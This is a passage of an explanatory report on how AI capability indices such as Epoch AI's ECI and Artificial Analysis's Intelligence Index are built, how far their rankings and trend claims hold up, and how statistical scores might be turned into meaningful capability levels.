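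Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart on the ECI, so a rise of 0.55 units equals roughly 13 ECI points. The conversion is approximate because the paper used a different set of scores and the high-effort version of GPT-5.

A single yearly rate may hide a change of pace. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI drew separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for earlier, non-reasoning models. Each line includes only systems that set a new record among their own kind. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The lines are based on only 13 and 10 systems, but the difference is large.

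Ho and colleagues also extended their trend to October 2028 and got a capability of about 4.4, which converts to an ECI of roughly 192, or 42 points above GPT-5. By November 2026, about a third of the way through the forecast period, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points above GPT-5. Progress has so far been faster than the forecast, which the researchers had called naive because it ignored everything that might speed AI up or slow it down.

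### Can the index detect a sudden acceleration?

Some researchers expect AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems do much of the research themselves. Ho and colleagues suggest that the index could give early warning of this. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to the task, since several may saturate in quick succession simply because they were about equally hard.

To test the idea, Ho and colleagues simulated systems whose capabilities began to rise faster at a known date, generated benchmark scores for them, and ran the usual fit. A second program then fitted two straight lines to the frontier systems and estimated the date at which the lines met. If the second line was steep enough compared with the first, the program classified the change as an acceleration.

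With moderate noise in the scores, the program detected a doubling in every system's rate of improvement within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every system accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

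The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If one period in ten contained a real doubling of speed and the method caught every one, a 38% false alarm rate would mean that fewer than a quarter of its alarms were genuine. Ho and colleagues recommend using it only to decide when to investigate further.

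On the real data, the program estimated that the pace changed in April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. This is just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so their detector would not have flagged the change.

Given the false alarm rate, this result would be weak evidence by itself, but the research group METR also found signs of a similar acceleration in 2024, of about 1.75 times, in the length of software tasks that AI could complete. The date is harder to explain, because the change in Ho and colleagues' data came several months before the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI's later analysis uses as the dividing line. Since so few systems set records in any one year, the data are stronger evidence that progress sped up than of when it did.

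### The latest values

Epoch AI updates the index as new results come in. The most recent figures for leading systems come from two issues of its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026; Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| System | Developer | ECI | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | November 11, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 | October 23, 2026 |
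| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 | October 23, 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 | October 23, 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 | October 23, 2026 |

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Hong gave both models and four others tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

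A system's published score can change even when the system doesn't. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an earlier analysis by Lee, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By October 23, their scores had risen by 3 and 2 points. New test results for these two systems may be part of the reason. But Epoch AI fits all the systems and benchmarks together, so other systems' results can also change these scores by changing the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks. A three-point change is within the usual margin of error, but the frontier takes about eleven weeks to gain that much.

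Anyone comparing values should therefore take them from the same edition of the index. Bogaart and colleagues report that Fable 5.2 scored above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. The trend line from September reaches 168 in mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 6 points above the line, at the upper edge of that interval, but some of the difference could come from the recalculation of the index since September.

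### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

Classical IRT works with individual questions, as in the Survey of Adult Skills, but the ECI applies the formula to whole benchmarks. For example, it uses a single percentage for a system's performance on all of MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions.

Ho and colleagues chose this approach because results for individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks, while overall scores usually are. It let them include more benchmarks and cover a longer period than earlier applications of IRT to language models, and they didn't have to run any new tests.

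Using benchmark percentages instead of answers to individual questions loses detail. If two systems get the same percentage by missing different questions, the ECI treats their results as identical, although classical IRT could tell them apart. Question-level data can also expose a faulty question, such as one that strong systems get wrong more often than weak ones, but the ECI just counts that question in the percentage.

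Using whole benchmarks also makes the results depend on how test designers group their questions. Ho and colleagues give the example of splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty. The questions and answers stay the same, but the fit now includes two scores instead of one, so those questions count about twice as much.

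## How far does the index depend on the benchmarks chosen and on using one scale?

The choice of benchmarks has little effect on the broad ranking of AI models, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. It has more effect on the order of the top few models and on the distances between them. Claims about the pace of AI progress depend on those distances, so they are less reliable than claims about which of two models is better.

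### The case for one number

Epoch AI took 17 benchmarks and compared how each pair ranked the models tested on both. The median rank correlation across pairs was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

Agreement was only slightly higher between similar tests. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as a maths test and a coding test. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two benchmarks agree on which of two randomly chosen models is better about 80% of the time when they are in the same category and about 75% of the time when they are in different categories.

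The ECI has a median correlation of 0.90 with these benchmarks. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because Epoch AI calculates the index from the same scores. The lowest correlation was 0.46, so the index is a poor guide to performance on at least one benchmark.

Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates can raise the correlations. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. Suppose developers release three models in each of three years, and every test ranks each year's models above those of the year before. Two tests that rank the three models within each year in opposite orders would still have a rank correlation of 0.80.

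Some of Epoch AI's benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and some pairs of benchmarks share only a few models. The median of 0.73 is therefore good evidence that one number can separate old models from new ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate competing models released in the same year.

### The "Claudiness" dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for patterns that a single number misses. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on.

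The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Epoch AI filled in each missing score from the five most similar models, giving more weight to the closest ones.

The first component captured about half of the variation. It gave every major benchmark a positive weight of similar size, so it seems to reflect general capability. The second was much smaller. Epoch AI doesn't give its share as a percentage in the text but calls it borderline significant, meaning that it was barely larger than components the same method finds in random data. The remaining components looked like noise.

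| | High on the second component | Low on the second component |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Simulated office work, operating a computer, playing the game Factorio | Understanding videos, visual physics puzzles, the hardest FrontierMath problems |
| Models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (two versions), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | GPT-5, GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini |

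The five highest models all came from Anthropic and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, which explains the name. The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. But Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores may have exaggerated the pattern. If the models most similar to one Claude model are other Claude models, its missing scores will be copies of theirs.

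Two models with the same ECI can therefore have different strengths. To show these differences, Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the main one. In September 2026, it gave GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. The maths score means that the model's maths results were what Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 170. The 6-point gap between maths and software engineering equals about five months of progress at the recent pace, so the general score could mislead someone who cares mainly about software.

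### Why do scores rise together?

The correlations have two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so a developer who improves it makes the model better at all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at the same time because customers want them all.

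Benchmark scores look much the same whether they reflect skill at particular tasks or a more general ability. AI history has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else, whereas early language models learned to predict text and became good at many tasks that had previously needed specialised programs.

Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding and agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries is stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy it if one general ability were enough. But that data might also improve performance elsewhere.

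If the contingent explanation is right, the correlations could weaken without any change in the benchmarks. A developer might move its spending from maths to biology, or train a model only to write software. Such a model could be extremely useful and still have a low ECI, as Epoch AI acknowledges about specialised models in general. A new training method could also improve some abilities much more than others.

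The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a single score works for human intelligence tests because human brains are similar to each other, and that it works for language models because they too are similar to each other. If people took AI benchmarks, or AI models took human intelligence tests, one number would summarise the results less well.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving models an unusual task that nobody had trained them for and checking whether the results still followed general capability. Such a task is hard to find because outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

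### Are ten points always the same amount of progress?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, but according to the essay on the y-axis, the steps are equal only because Epoch AI assumed a particular S-shaped curve. Benchmark scores are percentages, and the curve determines how much capability each percentage represents.

Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, the usual choice. Another standard curve comes from the normal distribution and flattens faster at the ends. The table shows how many points above a benchmark's difficulty each curve would place a model. Both curves are scaled to give 10 points for a score of 73%.

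| Score on the benchmark | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 10 |
| 88% | 20 | 19 |
| 95% | 30 | 27 |
| 98% | 40 | 34 |

Going from 95% to 98% is as large an advance as going from 50% to 73% on the logistic curve, but about 30% smaller on the normal curve. Real scores are noisy, so both curves may fit them about equally well.

The choice between these two curves probably doesn't matter much, because they nearly agree in the middle of the range, where every model in the index has at least four scores. According to the essay, using another curve would not change the broad picture.

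A bigger worry is that Epoch AI assumes every benchmark has the same shape of curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores can show which model is more capable but not by how much.

From 2024 onwards, researchers released many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, at about the time developers released models designed to be good at those things. According to the essay, the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The apparent acceleration in AI progress in 2024 could therefore come partly from the change in benchmarks.

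METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete seemed to confirm the acceleration, but they may have a similar flaw. METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend became steeper at about the point where models finished the first set and moved on to the second. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the essay's author calls the evidence for it far from conclusive. If it is right, the index and METR's measurements are not independent evidence of an acceleration.

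The best reply is to treat ECI points as predictions about test results, not as amounts of intelligence. On any one benchmark, a given gain in points always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Epoch AI reports yearly gains of 14 points for reasoning models and 6 points for earlier, non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a 14-point gain should roughly triple the odds and a 6-point gain should multiply them by 1.6. Outsiders can check these predictions without agreeing on what capability is.

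According to the essay, Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in a group of maths benchmarks and in a measure of task length, but did not find it on WeirdML.

Ho and colleagues also defend the scale by noting that their estimates of the best models' capability rise in a nearly straight line over time, even though their method uses no dates. A badly distorted scale would probably not produce such a simple pattern. But it could if test designers kept making benchmarks harder at a steady rate, so the straight line is only modest evidence that the scale's steps are equal.

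### How the mix of tests affects the result

The weights in Epoch AI's index come from a statistical fit, which gives more influence to benchmarks that separate models clearly. Epoch AI does not decide how much each subject should count, but its choice of benchmarks still affects this. If it adds five coding benchmarks and one maths benchmark, coding will count for more.

Suppose a model's coding results imply a capability of 160 and its maths results imply 150. With three equally informative benchmarks of each kind, its overall value would be about 155. With six coding benchmarks and three maths benchmarks, it would be about 157. Neither value is wrong, but the second gives more weight to coding.

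Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. These aims can conflict, since the most widely used tests are often close to saturation. Epoch AI also needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests that rank models by how often people prefer one answer to another. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative to aggregate scores, points out that averaging over an arbitrary mix of questions means assuming that people will use AI in similar conditions. A hospital and a software company, for example, would need different mixes.

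Missing scores are another source of bias. The fit assumes, in effect, that a model would do about as well on the tests with missing scores as on the others, after allowing for difficulty. That is reasonable if the gaps are accidental, but a developer may publish only its model's best results, which makes the model look better than it is. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones.

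Developers' own figures are still a large part of the evidence. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) analysed 4,605 scores, mostly from Epoch AI's public database. Developers had supplied 26% of them, and another 17% had no clear source.

### When test questions leak

Benchmark questions often appear online, and a model that saw the answers during training can score well without being able to solve similar problems. Zhu looked for signs of this in a capability scale much like the ECI. Ten benchmarks anchor that scale by linking models released before July 2024 with later ones. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on these ten benchmarks and 19% of the scores on the others.

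If a benchmark is sound, models with the same overall capability should get about the same score on it, whatever year they came out. Zhu could test nine of the ten anchors this way, and six failed. Leaked questions would explain this, but so would training on similar questions, which isn't cheating in the same sense.

Zhu then recalculated the scale without the six suspect anchors. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old order and the new. But the distances between their scores changed enough to affect the estimate of how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling.

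| How Zhu handled uncertainty in capability | Yearly price fall, all ten anchors | Yearly price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Range of plausible values (chosen in advance) | 40% | 29% |
| Correction for measurement error | 53% | 30% |
| Best estimates, treated as exact | 59% | 32% |

The change in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two changes are probably too large for that. Zhu's result applies to a different scale from the ECI, with its own anchors, but it still shows that a ranking can be almost perfectly stable when the distances are not.

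Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers can raise their scores by training their models on the same type of task, even without leaked answers. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, argues that the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others do. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

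### An index with visible weights

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, as an average of benchmark scores using weights it chooses and publishes. The company runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model, which avoids most of the problem of missing and selectively reported scores.

The company released version 5 on October 27, 2026. It gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a weight of 25% each, and divides each category's weight between two or three tests.

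| Test | What a model has to do | Weight | Private questions or answers | Compared with version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Work on long business projects | 15% | Yes | Kept |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out tasks across business apps | 5% | Yes | Kept |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | No | Kept |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 15% | Yes | New |
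| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks with typed computer commands | 10% | No | Kept |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carry out scientific research on a computer | 15% | No | New |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | Yes | Upgraded |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts (10%) and avoid hallucination (5%) | 15% | Yes | Upgraded |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions in many subjects | 10% | No | Upgraded |

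Artificial Analysis also removed three tests, which covered professional tasks, scientific programming and reasoning about long texts. Private tests now make up 60% of the index, a majority for the first time.

The index had already changed twice that autumn. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis released in June, the test of professional tasks had the largest weight, at 20%. By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had reduced that weight to zero and had changed or removed all ten of June's components. When it dropped the saturated science test GPQA Diamond in September, it said it had held back earlier changes to keep the index stable while developers released major new models.

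### Did the new version change the rankings?

Artificial Analysis hasn't published a full ranking of the same models before and after version 5, so it isn't possible to say how many changed places. But the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 points in version 5.

That would fit Epoch AI's suspicion that developers of open-weight models optimise more for public tests. But the gap was widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public, so such optimisation probably isn't the whole explanation.

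An earlier update did change the order at the top. Aigazine reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shared first place in version 3 with 73 points, and that Claude Opus 4.5 had 70. Artificial Analysis then replaced three of the ten tests for version 4, in January 2026. The models had not changed, but GPT-5.2 now came first alone with 51 points, and Opus 4.5 overtook Gemini 3 Pro, by 49 to 48.

The current leaders are just as close, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points in version 5 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Opus is 4 percentage points ahead on FrontierCode and 4 behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, and each test has a weight of 15%. Moving all of FrontierCode's weight to Terminal-Bench-Science would lower Opus's score by about 1.2 points relative to Astra's, enough to erase its lead.

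The table does not show all of the weighting. AA-Briefcase compares models' work in pairs and produces an Elo rating, as in chess. To turn the rating into a score from 0 to 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the overall index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 1.5 points, although the official weight would still be 15%.

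A weighted average also can't easily track progress, because scores from before and after a change in the tests aren't comparable. In August, Artificial Analysis gave the leading model, Claude Opus 5, a score of 63. The model's successor leads version 5 of the index with 58, because the tests are harder. An IRT index can add harder tests without resetting its scale. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index to follow capability over time.

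In late October, the two indices ranked four of the leading models in almost the same order despite their different methods. Both placed Gemini 4 Argon behind Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini was 3 points below the leader on the ECI and 8 points below on the Intelligence Index. These gaps can't be compared directly because the scales have different units, but Gemini looks close to the leader on the ECI and clearly behind on the Intelligence Index.

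### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

If benchmarks largely measure the same few abilities, a handful of questions should be enough to predict a model's results on many tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, April 2026) tested this by giving 65 language models more than 109,000 questions from 163 tasks, including maths, coding and business problems.

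Their statistical model is a multidimensional version of IRT. It gives each language model a general ability $\theta_g$ and three further abilities, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_3$. The chance of a correct answer to question $x$ is

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha_x(\theta_g + k_1\theta_1 + k_2\theta_2 + k_3\theta_3 - \delta_x)\big)$$

where $\delta_x$ is the question's difficulty, $\alpha_x$ is its slope, and $k_1$ to $k_3$ show how much it depends on each of the further abilities. A model that is weak in general can still have a good chance on a question that draws on its particular strengths.

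The researchers used the answers of 55 language models to estimate these values for every question. They then tested the remaining 10 models, and repeated the process with 20 different random splits. A program chose each new model's questions one at a time, taking into account the model's earlier answers. Questions are most useful when the model has about an even chance of getting them right.

After 16 questions, the program predicted each model's scores on 112 tasks the model hadn't attempted, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6. When the program also took into account how much processing each question required, it got the error down to 7 points with 85% less text for the models to process.

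This is strong evidence that existing benchmarks overlap, so a company that wants a rough idea of a new model's abilities doesn't need to run every test. The evidence for several abilities rather than one is weaker. When the program had to choose all its questions in advance, a one-dimensional version did about as well as the multidimensional one with up to 32 questions. The extra dimensions helped more when the program could adapt its choices or use more questions.

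The 112 tasks were new only to the model being tested. The other 55 models had already answered all of their questions, so the program already had data on how hard each one was and which abilities it drew on. Many of the tasks also came from the same benchmarks as the 16 questions. The study therefore doesn't show that answers to 16 questions can predict performance on a kind of work that no AI model has tried before.

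It also doesn't show whether the correlations are deep or depend on how the models were trained, because the 10 test models were probably trained in much the same way as the other 55. The main analysis excluded reasoning models, which now lead most benchmarks, although a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

An average error of 7 points is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one. But it is larger than the 4-point gaps between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, so a buyer choosing between those two models would still have to run the full tests.

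## How can a statistical score be turned into a meaningful level?

A score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index puts Claude Fable 5.2 at or near the top of the ranking, but it doesn't show what Fable can do. Turning the score into a level requires deciding which tasks a system at that level should manage and how often it should succeed. Exam boards have used expert panels to make such decisions for decades. For AI, one group of researchers has rated how demanding thousands of test questions are, and another has put human test results on the same scale as AI systems. Both methods replace judgements about AI systems with judgements about questions or people, which are somewhat easier to check.

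### What the index can show by itself

To make index values more concrete, Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score. This helps people who know the benchmark, but few officials know what a model must be able to do to score 60% on WeirdML.

Epoch AI has also compared the index with METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of that length. This gives some meaning to the difference between two systems' scores, at least for software, but it doesn't show where on the scale a competent programmer would be.

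### How exam boards choose a pass mark

Exam boards have to choose a cut score whenever they turn marks into a pass or a fail. In the Angoff method, which the American test specialist William Angoff described in 1971, a panel judges each question separately:

1. The panellists, who may be teachers or members of a profession, agree on what a borderline candidate is like. This is someone who only just deserves to pass.
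2. For each question, each panellist estimates the chance that a borderline candidate would answer correctly.
3. The organisers add up each panellist's estimates to get a pass mark, then average the pass marks.

If a panellist gives five questions 90%, 80%, 60%, 50% and 20%, the estimates add up to 3, so that panellist's pass mark is 3 out of 5. Panellists usually discuss their estimates and revise them before the organisers calculate the final mark.

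The bookmark method, which test developers introduced in the 1990s, starts from a fitted IRT scale:

1. The organisers arrange the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest.
2. Each panellist reads through the booklet and places a bookmark where a borderline candidate's chance of success would fall below a set rate, often 67%.
3. The organisers convert each bookmark into a score on the scale. After discussion and usually another round or two, they take the median as the cut score.

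A panel could apply the bookmark method to the ECI fairly easily, because the index already orders benchmarks by difficulty. The panellists might describe a system that can do a junior programmer's work, then mark the hardest benchmark that such a system should handle. They would need to know what the work requires, but not what any particular AI system can do, which the OECD's computer scientists disagreed about.

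Panellists would find it hardest to imagine the borderline candidate. Teachers have met many students who only just passed, and those students usually found the easy questions easy, but an AI system may solve a research problem and then fail a puzzle that a child could do. Panellists might also want a programming system to pass a hard coding benchmark but not care whether it can pass an easier one about videos, and a single ordered list doesn't let them express that.

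### How often does a system have to succeed?

Even if a panel agreed on the right benchmark, it would still have to choose a success rate. Under the ECI formula, a system must exceed the benchmark's difficulty by the natural logarithm of the required odds, divided by the slope. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so with a slope of 0.1 the system must be $\ln 4 / 0.1$, or about 14 points, above the difficulty.

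The table gives the result for a slope of 0.1 and for the two benchmarks whose slopes Epoch AI uses as examples.

| Success rate required | Slope of 0.1 | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 67% | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 80% | 14 | 17 | 7 |
| 95% | 29 | 37 | 14 |

These differences are large. With a slope of 0.1, increasing the required rate from 50% to 80% raises the required score by more than two-thirds of the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, AI would reach the level about a year later.

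The effect depends on the benchmark too. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, so a panel that required 50% would get the same cut score from either. But if it required 95%, it would get 182 from WeirdML and 159 from ARC-AGI. Fable 5.2, at 174, would be well above the ARC-AGI cut score but below the WeirdML one.

The model can't determine which success rate to require. A programmer who reviews every suggestion may be happy with an assistant that is right half the time, while a hospital would want far more than 95% from a system that calculates drug doses. The 67% used in the OECD's adult survey is also a convention.

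An expected score of 80% also doesn't show which tasks the system will fail. The system might solve each task four times out of five, or it might always solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never the other 20. In the second case, a user who could recognise the 20 hard tasks in advance could rely on the system for the rest.

### Rating questions instead of AI systems

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to identify the hard tasks in advance. They released their method in March 2025, and Nature published it in April 2026. Two of them, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin Jiang-Chen, used a similar approach for the OECD's metacognition scale.

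Each of the 18 rubrics covers a different demand that a question can make. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is, because an AI model may have memorised common ones, and how long it takes, because a model may make a mistake partway through a long one. A separate percentage shows how hard it is to guess the answer.

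Each rubric has levels from 0 to 5+, each with a description and example tasks. To make each level mean roughly the same in every rubric, Zhou and colleagues used the rule of thumb that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ should be able to solve a question at level $l$. The table applies this rule to examples from the quantitative reasoning rubric, which they publish in full.

| Level | Example | People who could solve it, by the rule of thumb |
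|---|---|---|
| 0 | Name the capital of Japan | Rule doesn't apply |
| 1 | Count the eggs in a small basket | Nearly everyone |
| 2 | Take 20% off the price of a $50 shirt | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | Work out when 100 bacteria that double every half hour will number 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | Use calculus to find the volume of a rotated shape | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+ | Design a drug trial that allows for several confounding variables | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

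The proportions aren't measurements, and some look wrong. For example, far more than one adult in ten can probably work out the price of the shirt. Zhou and colleagues leave a proper calibration to future work.

### One question, step by step

One of the questions is about a triangle ABC with sides AB = 9, BC = 10 and CA = 17. The point B′ is the reflection of B across the line CA. The task is to find the distance between the centroids (balance points) of triangles ABC and AB′C.

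A rater using the quantitative reasoning rubric can rule out levels 0 and 1 because the question requires more than counting or comparing. Level 2 covers simple sums such as the discount on the shirt. This question is harder because the solver must first work out the numbers needed for the last step. The three sides give the triangle's area, 36, and the area gives B's distance from CA, 72/17. B′ is twice that distance from B, and the centroids are a third as far apart as B and B′, so the answer is 48/17, or about 2.8.

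Level 3 fits this question well because it covers problems in which some of the necessary information has to be inferred or calculated. The question doesn't require advanced mathematics such as calculus, which level 4 does. The human raters settled on level 3, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same rating, though it got the question wrong when it had to answer it.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks in this way, scoring each question on all 18 rubrics. The result was nearly 290,000 ratings, far more than a human panel could produce.

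### Do people agree with GPT-4o's ratings?

To check GPT-4o, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 questions for each rubric. Three people rated each question independently, then met for a Delphi round. If their ratings differed by two or more levels, they discussed the question until they agreed. They settled smaller differences by majority vote.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index called $r_{WG}$, which compares the variance of the ratings for a question, $s^2$, with the variance $\sigma_E^2$ that would result if the raters chose levels at random:

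$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma_E^2}$$

With six levels, $\sigma_E^2$ is about 2.9. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 therefore give an $r_{WG}$ of 0.89, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.66. Researchers usually consider values above 0.7 good.

| Comparison | Average $r_{WG}$ |
|---|---|
| Human raters with each other, before discussion | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o with the human consensus | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the human consensus | 0.83 |
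| Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, with the human consensus | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o with itself, after reordering the answer options | 0.92 |

These figures aren't comparable with the kappas from the OECD's studies, which were much lower. Suppose two raters ignored the questions and tossed coins to choose between levels 2 and 3. Their average $r_{WG}$ would be 0.91, although their kappa would be 0. The real raters weren't doing this, because the sample included questions from across the scale, but a high $r_{WG}$ can still hide poor judgement about neighbouring levels. The raters had also helped to develop the method, so outsiders might agree less.

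The human raters disagreed partly because they misread terms or didn't know enough about the hardest questions. Some couldn't explain their ratings afterwards, perhaps because they were tired.

GPT-4o's large errors may be more systematic. The human raters gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 for knowledge of applied sciences, while GPT-4o gave it a 4. The human raters may have considered it pure biology, which has its own rubric. GPT-4o gave the higher rating in every large disagreement that Zhou and colleagues list, and they found no case in which it rated a question's main demand two or more levels below the human consensus. If GPT-4o tends to overrate how demanding questions are, AI systems that solve them will look more capable than they are.

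### From question levels to a system's level

Zhou and colleagues find a system's level on a scale by plotting its success rate at each level of demand and fitting an S-shaped curve. The system's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. They leave out questions that demand more on another scale so that, for example, a model doesn't lose points for reasoning when it lacked knowledge.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should solve about half of the questions at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. Requiring a success rate higher than half would give a lower number, as it would on the Epoch index.

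Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. If the researchers had repeated the level 5 questions hundreds of times in the test, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability, would have stayed the same. Its ability also doesn't depend on other systems' results, unlike an ECI value.

The levels can explain results that otherwise seem contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 90.5% on the maths benchmark GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, another maths benchmark. Someone could use these scores to argue either that the model can reason or that it can't. Its quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5, well above the level 2 that a typical GSM8K question requires. The hard OlymMATH questions mostly require level 4 or sometimes 5, along with high levels of other abilities.

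The choices behind the curve matter most for the best systems. The test has few questions above level 4, and OpenAI's o1, a model from December 2024, already answered 84% of all the questions correctly. Some of the strongest models' abilities are above level 5, where the test has no questions, so the result depends on the curve's assumed shape. That shape is partly set by an artificial data point that puts success at zero at level 20 and carries half the weight in the fit. Measuring current systems would require harder questions and probably more levels.

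### Can the levels predict success on new tasks?

Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each of 15 language models to predict which questions the model would get right. Each program's only inputs were the questions' demand levels and how hard the answers were to guess. To test the programs on new tasks, they left all the questions from some tasks out of the training data. In a harder test, they left out whole benchmarks.

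The accuracy of the program's predictions was measured with AUROC. Given a random question that the model got right and a random one that it got wrong, AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability of success. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions would score 1.

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the demand levels and guessability | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
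| GPT-4o's single rating of difficulty from 1 to 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The demand levels also predicted success on new tasks slightly better than a language model (0.79) that the researchers had trained on the full text of the questions. The probabilities predicted from the demand levels differed from the actual success rates on new tasks by about 2 percentage points on average.

This is good evidence that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard for AI. But on new benchmarks, all 18 rubrics together added only 0.05 to what GPT-4o achieved by simply rating each question's difficulty. Accuracy on new benchmarks also fell most for reasoning models, which now lead the field. The researchers had removed questions that two AI graders marked differently, so the method may do worse on real requests, which are often harder to mark as right or wrong.

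### Adding people to the index

An alternative is to keep the statistical index and score people on it too. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first did this with the scale from the paper by Ho and colleagues, because it considered a score such as 2.54 hard to interpret. An AI system at the lab's "Domain Expert" level is at least as accurate as human experts on a particular set of closed-ended tasks, but it can't necessarily do an expert's job.

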